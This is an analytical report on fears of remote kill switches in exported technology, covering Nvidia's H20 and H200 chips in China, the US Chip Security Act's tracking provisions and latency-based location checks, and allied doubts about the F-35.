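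The main engineering argument against a kill switch is that it creates a single point of failure. Sound security relies on several layers so that one flaw cannot bring down a whole system, whereas a kill switch would make every chip dependent on one mechanism. That risk is real, since if all of a country's data centres needed licences from one office, a fault there could halt them all. NVIDIA illustrates the danger by listing products that contain its GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines. Foster's proposal covered only chips under export control, though, and most casino machines probably don't need those.

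A more awkward problem for Nvidia is that it already runs a system with a single point of failure. Its data-centre chips trust firmware signed with its private keys, so a thief who copied those keys could sign a version that stops the chips. Nvidia accepts this risk because the signatures keep other attackers out. Someone could defend a kill switch in the same way, by arguing that its benefits outweigh the added danger. The post asserts that they never could, but it does not compare the benefits with the danger.

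Nvidia also warns that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker who gained control of one, by stealing a key or finding a bug, could hold a data centre to ransom or shut it down during a crisis. Even carefully designed hardware has bugs. Nvidia cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that the industry hurried to fix, and the Clipper chip, a failed American encryption scheme from the 1990s. The warning applies most strongly to a switch that anyone on the internet could try to reach. With a licence that lapses unless renewed, an attacker would have to block the owner's renewals until the allowance ran out, which would give the owner time to react.

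According to the post, there is also no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. Few people would disagree, but Foster had proposed the boot lock openly, in an interview with a news agency. A publicly disclosed lock can still have bugs, but buyers would know the lock was there and could ask for a lower price or buy something else.

The comparison with a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the customer's parking brake captures how a buyer would feel. It is less accurate about who would decide, because under Foster's plan American regulators would write the rules and chipmakers would have to follow them. It also leaves out the software. Nvidia's position is closer to that of a dealer who has no remote control but is the only one able to write the code that runs the brakes, and who offers the owner a new version every few months.

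Nvidia's denial depends most on a distinction between optional software, which the user controls, and a hardwired switch, which the user cannot remove. Nvidia considers features such as remote wipe on a phone acceptable. The distinction makes sense for monitoring programs, which an owner can delete, but much less sense for firmware. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and presumably has the same signature checks, so a lock delivered in a signed update would be software that the owner could not remove.

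Read literally, Nvidia's denial doesn't cover disabling through firmware or drivers. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches, and an update system that the manual describes and the owner operates is neither. Nvidia also promises in the post that its systems "never will be" built with such features. That promise may be sincere, but Congress could require the features by law.

A Chinese data centre can partly protect its H20s by keeping them off the internet and testing each new driver on a few machines before installing it on the rest. The test would catch an update that stopped the chips at once, but it might miss one set to take effect on a later date. Refusing all updates would be safer still, though the owner would miss newer CUDA features and security fixes. The more likely danger would then be that the chips slowly become less useful. A sudden shutdown would require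 something hidden in the hardware from the start.

### Guidance, licences and a pile of chips in Hong Kong

By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices were strictest about government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. One data-centre operator told the Financial Times that buying H20s when Chinese chips were available had become "politically incorrect".

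In December 2025, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the American government. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the formal rule came in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. No Chinese chip yet matches the H200 for training AI models, though Nvidia has newer ones. By May Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

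In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). This time Beijing was the obstacle. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could apply to buy limited numbers for training, with total approvals of perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to put Chinese processors first for inference, the everyday running of finished models.

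In August ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries of H200 chips under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The United States was thought to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet firms had received about 10,000 each, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border.

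On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped supplying US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, acting chief executive after Huang's brief resignation, told analysts that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, but that its forecast included no further sales. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

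These figures are hard to reconcile. Eight-chip H200 servers sold for about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or very roughly $38,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for little more than 60,000 chips, a tenth of the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. Nvidia's licensed price may well have been lower, but it can't have been a tenth of that. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded the sale of most of those chips, or the anonymous sources overstated their number.

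The quarter was poor but not disastrous by Nvidia's earlier standards. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in its 2025 financial year, an average of $4.25 billion a quarter for all products, and licensed Hopper chips alone brought in a little over half that average. With those sales gone, Nvidia's business in China depends heavily on weaker products that need no special permission from Washington. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about twice Nvidia's 2025 earnings in China, but the sales depend on Beijing letting the cards in and the companies paying for them.

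Prices suggest that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips, although James judged in August that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had already cornered the market. By the end of October an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year before. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China, cost over 20 million. Buyers would not pay so much for servers without a warranty if they had lost interest in Nvidia or feared that its chips might suddenly stop working.

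Sales may not recover soon even if Beijing relents, because Nvidia also faces opposition in Washington. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia now has to convince Chinese officials that the American government cannot control its chips, while assuring that government that the chips are under control.

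### Why did Beijing do it?

Schneider and Zhang think officials above the ministries must have approved the campaign against the H20, because an intelligence agency, a regulator and central state media all joined in within a few weeks. They also think each body had its own motives. Several explanations could therefore each account for part of the campaign.

The official explanation is fear of a shutdown, and it deserves more credit than Western commentary tends to give it. Chen (2025), an analyst writing in *For Nvidia*, heard from sources close to the regulator that it worried the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia's chips, and that it wanted to warn the company in advance. The regulator could have had this worry without anyone having found a backdoor. The worry also explains the timing. The H20 had been on sale since late 2023 without a summons, but in the spring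 and summer of 2025 American politicians began to propose tracking and boot locks. The strict line on government work is also consistent with this fear.

The 3 million graphics cards that China's largest internet companies want are hard to reconcile with a fear of a mass shutdown. The cards depend on Nvidia's drivers just as the H20 does, so a government with that fear ought to be alarmed by the demand. The government may still stop the cards at the border.

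Support for Chinese chipmakers explains some details of the accusation that security concerns cannot. Yuyuan Tantian complained that the H20 was slow and performed only 0.37 trillion calculations per second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. Electricity use would hardly matter if the chip had a hidden off-switch, but slowness and inefficiency are both reasons to buy from another company. The H20's return had also pushed Chinese technology firms into alliances to compete with Nvidia, according to Caixin Global (2025), and Huawei was due to release a new AI chip, the 910C, that year.

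But Huawei could not supply the whole market, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Beijing's policy on Nvidia's H200 in 2026 was roughly to let in a limited number for the work that Chinese chips did badly, as a government would if it wanted both a domestic chip industry and competitive AI companies.

The summons also came days after trade talks in Stockholm. If China accepted the H20 as an American concession, Washington could ask for something in return, so Chinese diplomats had a reason to cast doubt on the chip. The Ministry of Commerce denied that China had ever asked for it. Schneider and Zhang suggest that Beijing was holding out for something more valuable, such as chipmaking equipment or the fast memory that AI chips need. They add that a threat to Nvidia's sales might have pushed the company to lobby against the tracking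 bills, and the post of 5 August did give the bills' opponents some arguments. Bargaining is a weaker explanation for what happened next, when Washington offered the far better H200 and Beijing kept most of them out. Beijing could still have been waiting for a better offer, but that becomes less convincing with each month that the chips sit in a warehouse.

Offence at American officials' remarks probably shaped China's response to the H20. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had publicly described it as a fourth-generation chip that was not advanced. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 in China spiked afterwards. The two also said that the chip's return could curb Huawei's growth, so Chinese planners could see that every H20 they allowed in would serve an American aim. Offence alone would not have sustained the scepticism until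 November 2026.

The evidence so far suggests that industrial policy and a general fear of depending on American supply explain most of what Beijing has done. That fear doesn't depend on the chips having a backdoor. Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 with an export rule, and Nvidia announced the end of H200 shipments in November 2026 on a conference call. Companies that had planned around those chips lost their supply without anyone disabling a chip remotely.

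The split between training and inference could reflect either industrial policy or fear of a shutdown. It suits industrial policy because Chinese chips handle inference better than training. It would also suit a government afraid of a shutdown, because a company whose training chips stop loses some weeks of work, whereas stopping its inference chips also stops the services its customers are using.

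Better evidence would come from the conditions that Beijing attaches to its approvals. A regulator worried about remote disabling would tell buyers to keep the chips offline, freeze their firmware or give inspectors access to the code, and would apply the same rules to AMD's chips. A regulator that mainly wanted to help Huawei would set quotas and tighten them as Huawei's output grew. If trade were the main motive, Beijing would loosen the quotas after a deal. Import limits cannot protect the H20s that Chinese companies already own from a remote shutdown. If Beijing ordered companies to disconnect or replace those chips while they still worked and Chinese chips were scarce, that would be strong evidence that the fear was real.

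## American bills on chip tracking and Nvidia's change of course

When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, the best evidence it offered was a plan in Congress to put tracking features in exported chips. The main bill behind that plan is the Chip Security Act, which Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a House version with Foster, the Illinois Democrat who had raised the idea of a boot lock. By December 2026 chip tracking was part of the annual defence bill, and Nvidia was requiring some foreign customers to run software that shows where their chips are.

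The bill's earliest text left room for the US government to require an off-switch later. Drafts from August 2025 onward included wording meant to ease fears of such a switch, but did not fully rule one out.

### How the bill changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition is nearly circular, and broad enough to include a padlock or a boot lock. But the bill would clearly require Commerce to start by mandating some means of location verification on every advanced chip before anyone exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

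Huizenga's draft of 29 August 2025, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept the phrase and added examples. (The draft was so unfinished that it still contained a drafter's question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?") The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a text with a similar list in March 2026, and Huizenga put forward another version in June as the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In that version an exporter could satisfy the law in any of these ways, if Commerce agreed:

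- Inspectors visit the data centre from time to time and count the chips.
- A company based in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, certifies from time to time that it can account for all of them.
- The chips answer a location check over the network.
- The exporter uses some other method that shows convincingly that nobody has diverted the chips.

So the law could take effect without any chip reporting its location. The table compares the original bill with the two 2026 versions.

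| | May 2025, Senate | March 2026, House committee | June 2026, amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Any security mechanism, but it must verify location | Several options, including inspections and location checks | The four options above |
| **First deadline** | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, after a report to Congress at 210 days |
| **Reporting** | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Companies must report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it may be | Commerce may require such reports |
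| **Later additions** | Study within one year, and Commerce must impose whatever it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years, and Commerce may impose additions within two more | As in March |
| **Disabling** | Study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work | No duty to require features that hinder a chip | No duty to require features that hinder a chip, with kill switches as an example |

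The change in reporting may matter more than the longer deadlines. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter who received no signal from a chip had nothing to report, so a smuggler would only have to unplug it. Under the March 2026 text, a missing signal would lead to a report once the owner had had reasonable time to repair a fault. That would produce many false alarms, but it would also catch the most obvious way to cheat. In June Huizenga weakened the duty again. In the March wording, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, which the June text changed to "may include".

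Rehman, a campaigner for a pause in AI development who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on inspections. Data centre operators who know when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill empty racks or move suspicious equipment out. Nuclear inspectors make some visits without warning for this reason. Commerce could write surprise visits into its rule, though none of the versions requires it to.

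### Neither required nor forbidden

The bill of May 2025 orders the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, though it does not mention kill switches. If the department found such a method appropriate, it would have to require it on exported chips within two years. Within about three years of the bill's passage, exported American chips could have had a feature for slowing or stopping them after a theft, which amounts to remote disabling. Commerce would also have had to weigh the cost, the effect on performance and the risk of new security holes, so it might have decided against the requirement.

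By late August 2025, Huizenga's draft no longer included the study of changing a chip's functionality or a study of "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing. A new clause stated that the law does not require Commerce to demand mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The draft came four weeks after the Chinese summons and just over three weeks after Nvidia's post against kill switches, so Huizenga was probably responding to one or both.

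Supporters have made too much of this clause. In Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a group that lobbies on AI risks answers the charge that the bill requires a kill switch by asserting that it "explicitly forbids" one. The clause the group quotes is narrower. Lawyers call it a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest of the law. It prevents anyone from arguing that Congress ordered a kill switch, but it does not tell Commerce that it may not require one. The June version also leaves the department's other powers over exports untouched, and it lets Commerce add "enhanced" mechanisms later. **No version of the bill requires a kill switch, and none forbids one.**

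The clause still has some value, because a chipmaker fighting an order from Commerce could cite it in court as evidence of what Congress wanted, and officials would find it awkward to demand a feature that Congress had singled out. But it binds only the government, and only loosely. Nvidia could still choose to build a kill switch, so the law would not guarantee buyers that their chips lack one.

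### Into the defence bill

The House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives a count of 42 to 0. The two accounts may describe different steps of the same meeting, and neither suggests that the bill was contested.

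The measure's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga wrote the June amendment for that purpose. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Politico.

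A senior House Republican released the combined text, more than 4,000 pages long, five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It also contains a softened MATCH Act and a measure giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House could vote within days, but the bill would still need approval from the Senate and the president. Shepardson and Freifeld do not report whether the clause on kill switches survived the negotiations.

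A scandal gave the chip measures some of their momentum. American officials suspect that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia's chips, has links to Chinese intelligence, though China denies this. In November 2026, reports of a relationship between that executive and Jensen Huang turned a technical dispute about export enforcement into a question of whether Congress could trust Nvidia.

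### How a delay shows where a chip is

Of the options in the bill, the location check over the network is the one that comes closest to a permanent watch on a chip. It works like this:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves its hardware, and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature and multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

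Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the answer takes 4 milliseconds. The signal can have spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so

greatest distance = 200 km/ms × 4 ms ÷ 2 = 400 km.

If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be there, in southern Malaysia or on Sumatra. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

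The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables take detours, network switches delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip in the building next to the landmark might also take 4 milliseconds to answer, and the server could conclude only that it was within 400 kilometres. Added delay can only make a chip look farther away. A smuggler cannot make it look nearer than it is, because the answer cannot travel faster than the fibre allows.

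Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a determined smuggler could use a chain of microwave links to keep a chip farther away than the fibre-based limit allows. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light instead and accept a looser limit of 600 kilometres in the same example.

Only a fast answer is therefore good evidence of a chip's location. An answer after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one that is in Johor as declared but on a congested line. To tell them apart, the inspector needs a landmark close to the data centre, or several landmarks whose circles overlap in a small area. Checks are harder near a border, because if a data centre is 100 kilometres from China, even a landmark beside it has to get its answer within a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China.

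Because the distance is so hard to fake, an attacker would go after the signature. Someone who extracted the private key from a chip could put it in a cheap device, leave the device in the approved data centre and ship the chip to China. The landmark would still receive quick, correct answers. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult and may destroy the chip, so only governments and rich smugglers are likely to use this method. Most smugglers would let the chip stop responding, and the check would then work only if someone had to report that.

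A perfect location check would also miss a chip that stays where it should be but is used by the wrong people. According to Hendrix's transcript of a Senate hearing, Scott complained about Chinese developers using the internet to access American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Only rules about customers can address this. Commerce issued some such rules in November 2026, and according to McGuire, the defence bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips.

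### Nvidia's change of course

In August 2025 Nvidia was willing to accept optional, user-controlled software but nothing hardwired. That December it introduced data centre monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and in 2026 it released the product generally as Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes a free service with open-source code, which Nvidia promoted in May as a way for a company to see all its GPUs worldwide, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically.

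Meanwhile the industry was opposing the Chip Security Act. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately described the tracking he wanted as technically feasible, an account that Newsroom America summarised. Foster is one of the bill's sponsors and the story helps his case, but it is easy to believe because Nvidia itself gives customers a tool for locating their GPUs.

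On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies whose business is renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. Huang had returned as chief executive a week earlier and was due to face House investigators the next day. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

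Nvidia's shift was real but limited. The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the end of November, about a sixth of the reported number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The new rule does not apply to American cloud companies or to foreign firms that buy chips for their own use. It affects smugglers only if they go through a company that wants to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

Fleet Intelligence is no longer really optional for the customers it does cover. A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur can still delete the software, but it presumably can't expect more chips if it does.

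The tool reports each GPU's identity, location and health, and whether its firmware is genuine. The customer sees this information, and Nvidia presumably does too, since it runs the service. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would see it during an audit. In its announcement, Nvidia describes customers proving to the bureau where their chips are, but does not promise American officials a live feed. The June amendment would go further by letting Commerce keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips to supply the details.

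Nvidia has published nothing to indicate that Fleet Intelligence can disable a chip, and customers can check the open-source part of the program. It is less certain how well the program would expose a customer who lies about where a chip is, because that depends on how it determines location. A customer could fake a location based on the server's internet address by routing traffic through another country, but would need the chip's signing key to fake one based on responses the chip has signed.

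At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His admission helped supporters of tracking, because Nvidia could still object to the cost or design of a tracking law but hardly to its purpose. Scott had opened the hearing by asking whether American companies could hold such technology "without perpetual oversight", so Nvidia now faced distrust from its own government as well as from Beijing.

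### The case for tracking, and who makes it

Supporters point first to the scale of the smuggling. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal for votes in the March committee meeting, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At the unofficial price of an H200 late that year, that would be roughly 26,000 chips. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If that is right, smuggled chips reached one of China's leading AI laboratories despite paperwork checks by a small enforcement office.

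The strongest argument for tracking, though, is that it requires little new technology. Google already tracks its own AI chips. Nvidia has a working product and, if Foster's account is accurate, thinks the bill's requirements can be met. Under the June amendment, the law cannot be read to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A software update and a few dozen servers seem a small expense given the scale of the smuggling.

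The May 2025 bill also suggests that tracking could help trade, because Washington could allow "more international partners to receive streamlined and larger shipments" if it knew where the chips went. A government that cannot check where chips go tends to refuse to export them, so a buyer in the Gulf might get more chips by accepting a tracker than by resisting one. This is the supporters' best reply to the worry about lost trust. But the bill only asks Commerce for recommendations on looser controls, and buyers would have to accept tracking before they knew whether Washington would loosen any.

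Many of the people making this case want more than an end to smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast talked of winning an "AI Arms Race". Rehman wants Commerce to be required to keep a register of chips because it could later help to verify a treaty on AI. Both aims are legitimate, but they give a suspicious buyer reason to think that the law will be followed by further measures.

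### The case against

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, has opposed the bill. Its members would have to build and run the checks, answer for failures and explain them to customers. Rehman suspects that the association's pressure extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year, but offers no evidence. The industry is less likely to mention that effective tracking could also cost Nvidia sales, since Nvidia is paid for a chip even if a smuggler later carries it to China.

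The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* states the main technical objection to the 2025 version of the bill in its title. Any new function that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. The risk looks modest for a plain location check, because the chip only signs a number and sends it back. It would be much greater for the methods of changing a chip's functionality that the 2025 version told the Commerce Department to study. Dropping that study from the bill addressed much of the objection.

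Privacy is harder to settle. A cloud company may not want its rivals, or a foreign government, to know how many chips it has and where they are. The proposed register would hold that information for every covered chip outside the United States. Thieves would want it, and so would an enemy planning missile strikes in a war. The June amendment directs Commerce to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers enhanced mechanisms, and to be flexible in countries with strict data rules. It does not bar other uses of the register or specify who outside Commerce may see it.

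### From locating to disabling

A small change would turn a location check into a way of disabling a chip. After each successful check, the landmark server could issue a usage licence valid for a few days, and Nvidia could use a signed firmware update to make the chip require one. Under tracking alone, a chip computes as well as before if a smuggler unplugs its network cable. With the licence requirement added, it would stop working within a few days, as would the chips in an honest data centre if its landmark server broke down and wasn't restored in time.

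If Nvidia added a command for stopping GPUs to Fleet Intelligence's open-source code, somebody would probably notice. Customers watching that code might still miss a lock in the firmware, which sits beneath it and which they can't read.

Even without such a lock, tracking provides the list of targets that a selective off-switch needs. A vendor with that list can stop only the chips that have gone missing, or only those in one country, rather than ruining its own customers by stopping every chip of one model. The threat is then easier to believe because carrying it out would harm fewer customers. A buyer may therefore reasonably see tracking as half of a kill switch, even if the people who designed it had no such plan.

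Nvidia could also respond to a failed check without interfering with the chip, by refusing repairs, software updates or new orders. This would require no new technology or law. It would work slowly, but a neocloud that has promised its clients next year's GPUs would be harmed well before its current ones wore out.

The remaining barriers are mostly political. Under the June text, Commerce could begin requiring enhanced mechanisms about two to four years after the law took effect, and Congress could remove the clause on kill switches in any later defence bill. Data-centre operators buying chips today have to guess what the US government will want over the years they expect to use them.

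### Buyers abroad

China's regulator objected early, citing the tracking proposals against the H20. As a lawful customer, China has less to fear from the new rules now that Nvidia has stopped shipping it US-approved AI chips. The rules would hurt Chinese companies that rely on smuggled hardware, but those companies can't easily object in public.

In Southeast Asia the complaint is more about delay and suspicion than sabotage. Commerce's November rules list Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher risk of diversion, and require a licence to export advanced chips there. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules add new compliance work for honest customers who have already passed screening, and risk "vilifying an entire region". Rudometkin would still install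 Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get their chips approved. Rudometkin is one salesman for an American firm and earns money when the chips arrive, so these comments show little about what Malaysian officials think. But they fit the supporters' argument that buyers will accept a tracker in return for supply.

Reactions from the Gulf and Europe have attracted far less coverage, although the rules favour American companies over local ones there. Under the June amendment, an American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi could certify its own chips. A local company could do so only if Commerce considered it reliable, and might otherwise have to accept inspectors or location checks. Nvidia's software requirement likewise covers only neoclouds from outside the United States. European governments that already worry about depending on American cloud companies could object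 to this unequal treatment even if they did not fear a kill switch.

Congress has allowed for the possibility that buyers will turn to foreign chips. The June amendment would require the Commerce Department to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. The department could waive the tracking rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with a sufficient supply of untracked foreign chips. By then the foreign chips would already be on the market, and a waiver might not win back the customers who had bought them.

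## The F-35 fighter and allied fears of a kill switch

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. Twenty countries have signed up for it, most of them American allies, and the Pentagon's Joint Program Office manages their contracts, deliveries and support. In early 2025, newspapers and politicians in several of these countries began to ask whether Washington could switch the jets off. The F-35's buyers had chosen the jet partly to fight alongside American forces, whereas Chinese companies that bought Nvidia's chips already knew that the American government wanted to hold them back.

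### Why allies began to ask

Fear of a kill switch appeared in print before there was any dispute over the F-35. In January 2025, *Arrêtons d'être les valets des États-Unis* (Meulders, 2025), an article in the Belgian newspaper La Libre, opened with a scene set in 2027 in which President Trump has decided to take Greenland by force, Europe objects, and Belgian pilots climb into their new F-35s. The article cited experts who believed the Americans could make the jets unusable.

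In March, the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Within days, newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain were running stories about an F-35 kill switch, according to *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the defence news site TWZ. Trump was also threatening tariffs on Canada, suggesting that it become the 51st state, and hinting that he might not defend NATO members that spent too little on their armies.

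On 13 March Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that the United States "may bring limitations in use, maintenance, components". *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, an article on Lockheed Martin's website, quotes the remark. The next day Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of his country's F-35 purchase, citing the geopolitical environment. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* points out that neither man mentioned a kill switch.

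Partners had also complained about American control long before Trump's second term. Insinna (2019) reported, based on US Defense Department documents, that two countries had threatened to leave the program (*Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*). Several buyers have since set up firewalls to keep some of their data out of the jet's American-run logistics network.

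### Four denials

Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, was the first to respond to fears of a kill switch. "We have no indication that this is possible," he told a Belgian newspaper on 5 March, adding that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft".

In a firmer statement on 7 March, the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needs no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reposted the statement as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*.

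Lockheed emailed journalists on 8 March, pointing to the Belgian and Swiss statements. The Joint Program Office did not comment until 18 March, when two allies were already publicly rethinking their plans, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. "There is no kill switch," the office said, and it said that "well-established agreements" give every operator what it needs to fly the aircraft.

None of the four described an inspection. Switzerland had no F-35 to inspect, since its first was still being assembled in October 2026. The two customers whose word Lockheed relied on must have learned most of what they know about the jet from Lockheed and the American government. The denials are still probably true. TWZ found no evidence of a dedicated switch in any F-35, and building one would be reckless, because American pilots fly the jet too and an enemy might find the switch.

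But the Portuguese minister had asked about maintenance and components, and the answers on those were much weaker. Vansina meant to reassure when he said that the programme relies on spare parts circulating between user countries, but he was describing the dependence. The Swiss ministry conceded that Switzerland could be fully independent of foreign manufacturers only if it developed its weapons entirely at home, which it called unrealistic. The Joint Program Office said it remained committed to giving all users "the full functionality and support they require", but that promise depended on Washington's intentions, which buyers had begun to doubt.

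### What a cut-off would do

No country has lost American support while flying the F-35, so any estimate of how soon problems would appear after a cut-off is partly guesswork. The order of the problems is clearer.

Ground crews would notice the loss of the logistics software first. ODIN is gradually replacing the older system, ALIS. The software connects each fleet to the supply and repair networks. Crews also use it to load mission plans before take-off and to retrieve sensor data after landing. Within days, a squadron without it would have to plan flights and track repairs by other means. Buyers cannot write a substitute without access to the jet's code and interfaces, which the Americans control.

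Experts disagree about whether the jets could still take off. Éric Autellet, a retired general and former second in command of the French armed forces, said in Le Figaro's *Comment les Américains contrôlent les armes vendues aux Européens* that the United States can technically stop an F-35 from leaving the ground. He compared the jet to a Tesla that needs regular updates, but acknowledged that the details of the dependence are hard to know. France flies no F-35s and sells a rival, the Rafale. TWZ expects a cut-off fleet to keep some jets flying for a while, with badly reduced abilities, and the Swiss ministry says the aircraft processes its sensor data on board and can fight without a data link. TWZ's and the ministry's accounts are more plausible, because a fighter that needed a fresh connection to take off would also be useless to the Americans whenever an enemy jammed or bombed their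 networks.

The logistics network offers one route to something like a kill switch. TWZ has warned that a hacker could use ALIS or ODIN to feed the jets false information or disrupt their operations, and it raises the possibility that the American government could do the same. Doing so would break the contracts and might endanger every other fleet on the network, and it may not be feasible.

Mission data files would go out of date next. A mission data file holds models of the radars and other emitters that the jet may encounter. The aircraft uses it to identify threats from their signals and to calculate the "blue line", the route on which an enemy is least likely to detect it. Presumably a jet would keep the last file its crew had loaded. A year-old file would be good enough for escorting a stray airliner, but in a war the file could mislead the pilot within days or weeks of its last update,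 as the enemy moved missile batteries and changed radar signals.

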